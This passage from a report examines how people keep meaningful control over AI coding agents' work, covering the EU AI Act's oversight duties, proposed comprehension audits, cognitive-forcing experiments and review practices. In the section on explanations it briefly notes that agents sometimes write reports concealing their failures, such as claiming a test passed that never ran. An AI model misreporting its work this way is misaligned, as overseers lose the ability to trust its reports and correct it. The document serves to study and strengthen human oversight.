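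The two philosophers propose two conditions of their own. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. A payment queue that retries charges until one succeeds, even if the customer has already paid, fails this condition. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system. If the developer who approved the queue doesn't understand it, and nobody at the company that made the agent has ever seen the shop, there may be no such person.

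Sterz and colleagues require the person at the controls to understand the system, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that person to be someone else, such as a designer. This looser standard is more realistic for large products, but it helps less in an emergency if the designer can't be reached.

Power and knowledge may also affect each other. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt, which may differ from how much they knew. But if people who can't change anything feel they know less, they may also make less effort to learn.

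### Oversight as an excuse

Rules that require oversight can do harm if people can't carry it out. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents on such oversight, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. The algorithms include tools that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if the decisions receive "meaningful human review".

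According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. Requiring it anyway makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the official who approved its decision.

Green therefore proposes that an agency should explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

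The evidence that people are poor checkers doesn't by itself show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms, since some agencies would have adopted them anyway. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight more mixed, and cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. Software is also easier to check than many of the decisions Green discusses. A developer can run the payment code and see what it does, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

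Green's demand for evidence applies well to software. A company that tells customers "a person reviews every change" could plant faults among the changes and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch few, the promise gives customers false confidence.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In the text that Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the overseer must be able to

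- "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

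The law doesn't specify how well an overseer must understand the system or how anyone should test this. Its requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". Sterz and colleagues point out that the law is very concrete about the stop button but vague about understanding. It doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs, although a recruiter can't judge a ranking of applicants without knowing what information the system used. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but courts will have to decide whether a system that follows them also meets the law's requirement of effective oversight.

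The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* objects that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. Most laws about competence have the same limit, but a law can require an examination, and Article 14 doesn't.

Article 14 also covers few of the people who oversee AI-produced work. It concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use, and a coding agent that builds an online shop wouldn't normally be high-risk. If an agent writes a hiring tool, Article 14 protects the recruiter's ability to understand what the tool can and can't do, but doesn't require any developer to understand its code.

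These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Courts are therefore unlikely to decide for some years what "properly understand" means.

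### The case for relying on others' work

*The oversight paradox* sets a much stricter test than Article 14, requiring that the overseer still be able to do the job without the AI. By that test, hardly anyone controls the work they are responsible for. A hospital director can't perform heart surgery but can close a surgical unit whose patients die too often. A surgeon relies on an anaesthetist's judgement and on a scanner that the surgeon could not build or repair. Programmers rely on compilers, and few ever read the machine instructions that compilers produce.

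Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. Someone who could never work out a timetable for 900 pupils can check that no pupil has two lessons at once. The online shop can check every night that each paid order has exactly one charge, even if nobody knows how the queue works. That check will still be useful if an agent rewrites the queue every week, and it may catch faults that a careful reader of the code would miss.

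Even when people wrote all the code, nobody understood the whole of a large program. Companies relied on tests, specifications and colleagues who each knew some of the parts. Requiring one overseer to understand everything an agent wrote would hold AI-produced code to a standard that human-written code never met. The time might be better spent writing more checks, particularly since people who read code also miss faults. In the port of Bun, Sumner's team got most of its evidence that the new version worked from tests rather than from reading a million lines of code.

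This argument refutes the idea that overseers must be able to reproduce the work. But tests, specifications and shared knowledge may not always be enough, because people can rely on surgeons and compilers for reasons that don't always apply to AI agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Programmers can ignore machine instructions because a programming language defines what each valid line of code means, and a correct compiler must preserve that meaning whichever instructions it produces. The request "retry failed payments" has no such definition, so the AI agent has to decide much of what it means.

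A team can create something similar for itself by specifying what enters and leaves the queue, writing tests for this, and forbidding the agent to change the specification or the tests. Within these limits, not knowing how the queue works is much less dangerous. But somebody has to choose the limits and know what the tests leave out. For example, the nightly check for one charge per paid order won't reveal orders that the shop loses before payment.

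The hospital director doesn't need to understand heart surgery because the surgeon does. The director can ask the surgeon to justify an operation and have another surgeon review the notes, and a careless surgeon can lose the right to practise. Compilers likewise have engineers who understand and repair them. In both cases, the person in charge lacks the understanding but can reach somebody who has it, which also satisfies the tracing condition. When a team accepts an agent's code and none of its members understands that code, there may be nobody to ask.

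The team could ask another AI to explain the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produces. The explanation may well be correct, and an AI that has just read all the code may explain it better than a colleague who wrote it two years ago. But an overseer who can't judge the explanation is relying on one AI system to check another. Bodkin and colleagues support using AI reviewers, but argue that they can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that they are adequate.

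The failures of surgeons and compilers are also well documented. Thousands of patients have had the same operation, so doctors know its usual complications and a director can compare death rates between hospitals. Compiler faults come to light because so many people use the same compiler. The code an agent writes for one shop has no such history, and a new version of the agent may make different mistakes from the last. Results are a good guide where failures are frequent, visible and easy to reverse, but a poor one to failures that nobody thought to test for.

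So the comparison suggests that a team can keep meaningful control without understanding the inner workings of many parts, provided that somebody on the team knows what the product must never do, what the checks don't cover and who can repair each important part. This requires much less than one person understanding everything, but more than a veto and a set of passing tests.

### A threshold for empty oversight

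Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a minimum level of understanding below which oversight is empty. They call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It varies with the job, and an overseer above it can still

- check an output for more than whether it sounds plausible;
- reconstruct the reasoning behind the work, under time pressure, when something fails;
- recognise when the case is outside the system's limits, and stop or call for help.

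An overseer whose understanding falls below the threshold can still approve the AI's work but can no longer control it. Lin and colleagues don't ask people to keep every manual skill. A developer can forget a programming language's syntax but must be able to reason about what always has to be true of the program, how it can fail and what its design is meant to achieve.

They think oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While everything works, the AI makes up for what people no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss. Then an unusual failure occurs, and nobody can work out which assumption was wrong. To detect the loss earlier, they propose occasional checks without AI help. A developer might have to find a planted bug, trace the cause of a past incident or explain the reasons for a design before extending it.

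If people fall below the threshold, Lin and colleagues want the organisation to redesign the work, change the overseer's role or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. They also argue that responsibility should be proportional to a person's ability to verify and intervene. This would prevent the blame-shifting that Green describes, but only if organisations admitted that their overseers lacked that ability.

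Nobody can yet measure how much understanding meaningful control requires. Lin and colleagues give no number, validated test or data of their own, and their graph of understanding falling below the threshold is an illustration. Researchers can measure some of the abilities involved, as Oertel and colleagues did when they timed people looking for planted faults, but fault-finding scores don't establish the minimum needed for meaningful control.

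To find a threshold, researchers could test many overseers' understanding without AI, then put them through realistic failures and see whether success drops sharply below a certain test score. The experiments on taking over from automation can't show this because they compared levels of automation, not levels of understanding. If success falls steadily with the score, there is no natural threshold, and somebody has to choose a pass mark. A chosen pass mark can still be useful, as it is in driving tests.

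Lin and colleagues also claim that strength in one of the three abilities can't compensate for weakness in another. That seems too strict for a team. A developer who can't reconstruct what went wrong, but knows when to call someone who can, may be a good overseer. Lin and colleagues partly accept this when they propose that teams, as well as individuals, can hold the understanding.

They answer the objection that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary much as Bainbridge would, by arguing that rarer failures give people less practice. But total harm may still fall. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its overseers miss 40. If a better agent makes ten and its overseers, now out of practice, miss eight, they catch a much smaller share of the mistakes, but the product is still much safer because fewer get through. The case for a threshold is therefore strongest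 where a single missed failure could do enormous damage.

### An oral examination for research teams

Bodkin and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. They want direct evidence that people understand the work, partly because review comments per line of code have fallen in open-source AI projects. They propose a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis.

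The auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may include hundreds of commits (individually saved changes to the code) in many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

The auditors first study the code, the records and the results without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice and ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. The team can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No one has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one of the people responsible has to give an adequate answer, and the required depth varies.

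| Required depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model, and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row exempts people from explaining more about AI models than the industry understands. This is fair to the people in the meeting, but it bases the standard on what anyone can know rather than on what control requires. A team could therefore pass the audit and release a model whose most dangerous behaviour nobody can explain.

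A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less critical part or one that arose because someone left. It fails if it has even one critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part.

After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit keeps failing, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. When an expert leaves, colleagues who build on that person's work must recover the lost understanding by a deadline. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

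A failed audit must not affect individuals' performance reviews. This should make people more willing to admit what they don't know, although colleagues will still know whose answers stopped a release.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues work out how many random audits would probably uncover a widespread problem. They don't give the formula, but it is easy to derive. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. One random audit misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and n audits all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least c of finding one or more failures, the auditors need

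1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ c

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up.

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, n is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75), or 16.01, which rounds up to 17. The formula reproduces all the figures that Bodkin and colleagues report. The row for a 1% failure rate was added for this report.

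| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter are enough to detect that a company has lost most of its understanding of its product, but not to find a rare gap in a critical system. To find such a gap, auditors have to choose contributions that look risky, and the formula no longer applies when they do.

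Finding one failure also gives little information about how common failures are. If one of 17 audits fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 29%. If all 17 pass, up to about 16% of contributions could still be inadequate (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70%, they would need 24 audits instead of 17. The calculation also assumes that each audit is an independent random draw. An auditor who saves time by examining five contributions from one team learns mostly about that team.

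### Licences for reactors and aircraft

Other industries examine people before letting them operate dangerous machines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator for a particular plant. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, partly in a simulator, and working operators repeat the operating test every year. American pilots take an oral examination as well as a flight test, and need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft. Bodkin and colleagues cite both systems as precedents for testing what people understand.

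These examinations require people to act as well as explain. A reactor operator must handle a simulated fault, while a research team in a comprehension audit only answers questions. Auditors could add one of the exercises Lin and colleagues suggest, such as finding a planted bug, to see whether a team that explains its system well can also repair it.

Licensing reactor operators also works because engineers understand the physics and reactors change little, so what an operator learned last year is mostly still true. AI models are less well understood, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, and the software around them changes constantly. Someone licensed to oversee a company's training code in January might no longer understand it in June. This is a good reason to examine particular pieces of work instead of issuing a general licence.

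Even where licences suit the job, the people who hold them may still struggle to work without automation. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested were all qualified, but nearly all made significant errors when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Examinations maintain only the abilities they test, and only if people retake them often enough.

### What audits cost and whether they would work

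Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access to internal systems. Each audit would take about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours, which a large AI company could easily manage.

The estimate leaves out a larger loss. If staff don't currently understand the AI's work, the company will produce less while they study it enough to pass. The audits are meant to slow down work that nobody understands, but the slowdown also gives a company racing competitors a reason to keep the standard low. Outside auditors may accept a low standard if they depend on the company for money or access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, but neither commitment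 includes testing what staff understand.

Teams might also cram. The short notice is meant to prevent this, and auditors can compare answers with records from when the team approved the work. A team that crams successfully does understand the audited contributions, but these represent hundreds of others that nobody will have crammed for. The records are imperfect protection, because an agent can write a convincing account of the team's reasons on the day the team approves the work.

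A team may fail because its members have forgotten what they once knew. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to judge what people understood when they approved the work, but what those people understand now matters at least as much for control, because they may have to repair the work at any time.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. One of their criteria for a successful pilot is that two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. But the auditors can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both mistake fluency for understanding. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that if the pilot finds few gaps, they won't know whether staff understand their work or the audits are too weak to find the gaps.

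A pilot could reduce this uncertainty by including a few engineers who should fail because they have read only an AI-written summary of a contribution. The company would not tell the auditors which engineers these are. If the auditors pass them, the audit measures how well people can talk about a system rather than whether they understand it. The company could also record how quickly audited teams later repair real faults, since the audit is useful for control only if the teams that pass handle them better.

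## Designing tools and reviews that keep overseers informed

A comprehension audit can reveal that a team doesn't understand its product, but only after the team has approved the work. Better tools and review procedures could help earlier, while overseers are still deciding what to approve. But it is hard to tell which ones work. Overseers may like a tool without catching more faults with it, and even if they do catch more, they may still be unable to explain how the product works.

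### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can accept an answer. Checklists serve this purpose in medicine and aviation. In a common version for AI tools, people must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Under the forcing conditions, people either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion,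 or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse in those cases than people without AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. By a rough estimate from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. This would be a good trade for an online shop's payment code, where rejecting a sound change causes a delay and accepting a bad one may charge customers twice.

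Participants in this experiment found the forcing designs more complex. But when they rated whether they would like to use the system frequently, forcing averaged 3.62 out of 5 and plain explanations 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Only those who enjoy hard thinking significantly preferred the plain explanations. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that help them. The better evidence for this is that people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which design works, but these results don't show that overseers would refuse to use forcing.

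The experiment measured how well people caught errors in a choice from a short list, not their understanding. Developers also can't write a full solution before looking at each of the agent's, because then they would have no reason to use an agent. But they can first write a sentence or two about what a change should do.

### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After reading, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both,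 and a fourth did neither.

People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who did the what-if exercise accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but this is true only in comparison with the other exercises.

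The researchers' further analysis makes even that doubtful. When they adjusted for differences between participants, the order of the groups reversed exactly, and the people who answered the assumption questions became the least accurate. The order of the tasks also reversed, so that people appeared more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones. This might be a mistake in coding the results, in which case the adjusted analysis would support the assumption questions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either exercise.

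Separate interviews with 12 people do show how such a question might help. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The question about assumptions prompted them to go back to the plan, where they noticed that the AI had relied on information nobody had given it. Similarly, a developer might notice that a plan to retry payments assumes that a payment without a reply never went through.

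Participants in the main experiment rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone. They weren't significantly better at spotting errors.

### Why explanations often fail

In the meal experiment, each explanation gave the amount of carbohydrate a replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Those numbers could be right even when the suggestion was useless because the AI had already failed to recognise an ingredient, such as rice. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could have spotted the omission by comparing the list with the picture, but few seem to have done so.

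An explanation can also make people less careful. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier research found that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining the explanation itself.

Coding agents also produce reasoning traces, the text a language model writes as it works through a task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these are long and dense and don't always reflect what led the agent to act. Agents also sometimes write reports that conceal their failures. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. This can reveal that the agent never ran a test it reported passing, but not whether the test was any good.

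Explanations seem to work better when they leave people something to work out. Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments with partial explanations, which withhold some of the AI's reasons, and contrastive ones, which compare its choice with a plausible alternative. Both reduced overreliance, and in some cases people also learned more. Tools can also help by showing people where to look. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which programmers edited AI-written code faster when the tool highlighted the parts they would probably need to change. Highlighting based only on the probability the model had assigned to each piece of code didn't help.

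Tests can easily make explanations look better than they are. Asking people to predict an AI's output from its explanation makes them read the explanation, which they may not do at work. Participants can also repeat the explanation as their answer. *TARS* (2026) evaluated a tool that explains code inside the editor and adapts to the reader. Each participant studied two pieces of Java code with the tool and two without AI. To discourage participants from repeating the explanations, the study blocked copying and told them not to reproduce the text word for word. People can still paraphrase an explanation they don't understand, so asking what would happen if the code changed would be a stronger test.

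### A map of the program

Vibe-GUIDE, a prototype by Chou and colleagues, puts a map of the program beside the chat with the agent. The map has up to about eight cards, each representing one function of the program, such as budget tracking, and labelled arrows show how the functions affect one another. A language model draws the map and updates it after each change. Cards blink while the agent works on their files, and the changed ones stay highlighted afterwards. A developer can open a card for more detail or use it to request a change, which the agent then makes in the code.

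Chou and colleagues randomly gave eight developers the map and another eight the same tool without it. Everyone used the agent to add three features to Python-Markdown, a package that converts plain text into web pages. Each feature built on the previous one. Participants had 15 minutes per task and spent any time left over inspecting the code, so neither group could learn less just because it finished early. All participants passed every test. The table gives the median results.

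| | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions on a feature they had not changed, out of 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Points for how parts relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact locations in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Both groups earned 44 points for understanding the features they had built, but they knew different things about them. The developers with the map earned 37 of their points for relationships and 7 for locations, while the others earned 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues argue that relationships are more valuable, because a developer can search for a forgotten location but may have to read several files to work out how parts fit together. That seems right, and understanding the whole product depends largely on knowing how its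 parts fit together.

The evidence is weak, however. With eight people in each group, every comprehension difference in the table could be due to chance. Participants also kept read-only access to the tool during the test, so those with the map could look up some of the relationships. The test measured what people could find out with the map as much as what they understood. Looking things up may be enough for an overseer who always has the map, unless the language model has drawn it incorrectly. Both groups earned only about a third of the available points on features they had finished within the past hour.

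The clearest difference was that only the developers without the map slowed down on the later tasks. The map may have saved the others from working out the program's structure again each time, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

The developers used the map mainly for viewing rather than for directing the agent. They began 43 of their 47 requests in the chat, and one person made the other four. After 19 requests, the map showed which parts the agent had changed, and in nine of those cases the developer looked into one of those parts before making another request. All eight developers admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Participants in both groups said they had pasted the task description straight into the agent, which left them little reason to consult a map. The map also shows where a change happened but not why, so it lacks the reasons Naur considered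 essential.

### The size and timing of reviews

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed articles by practitioners, many of whom recommend small changes. One practitioner never generates more than they can review in a sitting. Small changes are easier to undo, and a reviewer can keep an entire change in mind. But dividing an 800-line change into eight smaller ones doesn't reduce the reading. It helps understanding mainly if the agent waits for each review before continuing, so the overseer can correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it.

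Reviews can also be too small. A single command rarely shows what an agent is trying to achieve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present it as a whole. For the shop's payment queue, a unit might include the rule for retries, the code that records charges and the tests for both. A reviewer who sees the rule on Monday and the recording code on Thursday may miss a conflict between them.

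A team can follow these recommendations together by choosing features small enough to review whole, rather than cutting a large feature at arbitrary points. When work can't be divided that way, as with the translation of Bun, the overseer can study the rules the agent will follow and a sample of the results, as Sumner did.

The best time to question a design is before the agent writes the code, when changing it takes almost no work. Claude Code users often reject plans at this stage, though the finished code still needs review. No experiment seems to have compared small changes with logical batches, or early reviews with late ones, by testing what the overseers understand.

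### Recorded reasons and questions before merging

Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues also suggest that developers record what problem each change solves, why they chose their approach, what they gave up by choosing it, and which unusual cases they know about. This would preserve facts that may not be clear from the code, such as the payment company's limit on calls per minute. An agent can write such a record in seconds, but one practitioner warns that an AI asked for reasons may "invent a confident-sounding reason". It would be safer to record the reasons at the time of each decision and note whether the developer or the agent made it.

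A comprehension gate requires developers to show that they understand a change before they can merge it. One practitioner describes setting up an agent to quiz the developer and block the change until they can explain it. Another wants at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it reaches customers. Unlike an audit, which samples finished work, a gate applies to every change it covers.

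Gates will do little good if developers can answer the questions from the agent's summary. "What happens if the payment company's reply arrives after we have tried again?" is a much better question than "What does this change do?" because the developer has to follow the code through a case the summary probably leaves out. Yet if the agent that wrote the code also writes the questions and marks the answers, it may overlook the same case in all three. Developers in a hurry can also have another AI answer for them.

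None of this advice comes with a controlled test, and some of it conflicts with the evidence. One practitioner suggests letting the agent propose code and typing it in by hand to build a mental model, but retyping made no visible difference in Shen and Tamkin's trial. A more promising suggestion is for the developer to specify each function's name, inputs and outputs and have the agent fill in the rest, because the developer then makes some of the design decisions. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who restated requirements in terms of the code understood somewhat more of it, but they had chosen to work that way, so the restating may not have caused the difference.

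### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues list many methods for supporting overseers but don't test them. The table covers the methods that a tool can provide. "Untested" means there seems to be no experiment on whether the method helps people understand an agent's work or catch its mistakes.

| Remedy | Example in the online shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to an answer first, or choosing when to see the AI's | The developer writes down how retries should work before opening the change | Forcing designs as a group helped people catch errors about meals; untested on code |
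| Reasoning probes | The tool asks what the approval assumes | Unclear results for writing plans |
| Action gating | The agent stops before issuing refunds and may offer alternatives | With an ordinary prompt, most testers approved a dangerous command; untested with alternatives |
| Limits on what the agent may do alone | The agent can change page layouts but not payments | Untested |
| Batch review | The agent presents the whole retry feature at once | Untested |
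| Automated pre-checks | A program checks for duplicate charges before review | Can catch faults; untested for understanding |
| Interfaces that direct attention | A map highlights the parts that changed | Vibe-GUIDE suggests better knowledge of relationships, in a very small sample |
| Tracking requests for evidence | The tool notices that a reviewer no longer asks for details of risky changes | New proposal, untested |
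| Comparing the agent's style with reviewers' fatigue | The company checks whether summaries become easier to skim as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |

Tools could also record how long each review takes. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, Mitchell and colleagues think reviewers may be paying less attention. Reviewers may also be faster because they know the code better. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever a company measures. For example, a developer who knows that reviews are timed can leave a change open during lunch.

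### One change reviewed in two ways

Suppose an agent changes the shop's payment queue so that it retries a payment when the payment company doesn't reply in time. A missing reply doesn't prove the payment failed, since the company may have charged the card before the connection broke. Every attempt at a payment should carry the same reference number, so the company can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But the agent's code creates a new number for each attempt, so some customers will pay twice. The tests still pass because they cover only declined cards.

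One developer reads the agent's summary, sees that the tests have passed and merges the change. Another first spends three minutes writing down predictions, including that a retry should reuse the reference number. This developer then reads the 120 changed lines, which takes 18 minutes at 400 lines an hour, and spends four minutes writing down what happens after a late reply. These times are invented, but the difference between the two developers' review times is realistic.

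| | Approve when tests pass | Predict, read and explain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Knows what the change is for | Yes | Yes |
| Knows what happens after a late reply | No | Yes |
| Knows why the reference number must stay the same | No | Yes |
| Knows what the tests leave out | No | Yes |
| Double charge | Missed | Probably caught |

The prediction is important because the faulty code looks reasonable. Each attempt gets a reference number, which seems tidy to a developer who only reads the code, but one who has already written "reuse the number" can compare the code with that prediction. This works only for someone who already knows that payment companies use such numbers. A developer who doesn't may predict that the queue will "try again", find that it does, and approve the same fault 23 minutes later.

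Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, people found far fewer faults in unfamiliar code than in their own. Predicting and explaining might help a reviewer close part of that gap, but nobody has measured how much.

The extra 23 minutes can still be worthwhile. If careful review later allows a ten-minute fix instead of the four-hour investigation that one practitioner described, it saves 230 minutes. It therefore makes up for the extra time if this happens after at least one change in ten. That is unlikely for a new button colour but plausible for payments, where a fault also leads to refunds and lost customers.

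A developer with 40 changes to review each week would need almost 17 hours to review them all this way, compared with 80 minutes to approve them when the tests pass. Reviewing only the eight riskiest carefully and approving the rest when the tests pass would take about four and a half hours. Practitioners suggest giving the most human attention to logins, payments, data deletion and database changes. The developer still has to recognise which changes are risky, because a change to the layout of the checkout page may look harmless but let a customer press "Pay" twice.

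## Staffing, practice and incentives to keep understanding

Every week, an employer pays for four and a half hours of careful review and for the time a developer needs to learn which changes are risky. The benefit comes only when the AI fails in a way it can't repair, which may not happen for years.

### The employer's calculation

Suppose a company that processes payments has two engineers spend part of each week studying its system and repairing faults in it without AI. This costs $100,000 a year. Each year there is a 10% chance of a failure that the AI can't fix, and such a failure costs $1.5 million more if nobody understands the system. The engineers' understanding therefore saves $150,000 a year on average, and the company should pay for it. (All these numbers are invented.)

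Now suppose customers bear 60% of the extra loss, because their payments go missing and their contracts don't entitle them to compensation. The understanding then saves the company only $60,000 a year. Dropping the practice would gain the company $40,000 a year and cost its customers $90,000.

If the engineers stop practising, they may also earn less when they change jobs, and their old employer doesn't bear that loss. Suppose it comes to $40,000 a year for the two of them.

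| | Company bears the whole loss | Customers bear 60% of it | Everyone's gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss avoided each year | $150,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Engineers' future pay | not counted | not counted | $40,000 |
| Cost of the practice | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Net gain each year | $50,000 | −$40,000 | $90,000 |
| Lowest yearly chance of failure that justifies the cost | 6.7% | 16.7% | 4% |

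The engineers could accept lower pay in return for time to practise. If they gave up the full $40,000, the company would just break even. But the engineers would have to notice that their skills were fading and know what those skills were worth elsewhere.

The 10% is the hardest number to estimate, and it should include more than faults in the AI. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) cites a case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a company whose accountants relied on highly automated software. The software hadn't broken down, but when the company replaced it with a less automated system, the accountants could no longer carry out one of their own processes, and the company's work was in disarray.

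### Expertise that needs upkeep

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the same problem for a whole economy. They assume that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking the result depends on scarce experts:

Cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience

Checking can take milliseconds, as when a compiler reports an error, or years, as when an investor waits to learn whether a company was a good bet and is liable for any mistake in the meantime. Experts can often foresee how something will turn out, so experience makes checking cheaper unless their wages rise faster than their efficiency. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company will use AI for these without checking if a failure would cost the company itself less than checking would, as in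 the second column of the table.

In the model, expertise fades unless people keep it up:

Yearly change in expertise = δ × educationᵞ × (hands-on work + σ × simulated practice)¹⁻ᵞ − d × expertise

Here δ is how fast people learn, γ is how much theory matters compared with practice, σ is how realistic the simulations are, and d is the share of expertise that fades each year. If AI takes over all the hands-on work and nobody practises, the first part of the formula is zero, however much education people get. If d is 10%, half the expertise is gone in about seven years. Beginners lose the routine work that used to train them, which Catalini and colleagues call the Missing Junior Loop. They recommend simulated practice, which AI could make cheaper, and liability rules that make companies pay for the damage they cause.

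The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work, so Catalini and colleagues assume that overseers learn nothing from overseeing, which is the point in dispute. But participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues learned something about the code from directing the AI. If checking counted as even weak practice, expertise would settle at a lower level instead of disappearing. Catalini and colleagues don't fit the model to data, so it can't be used to estimate that level.

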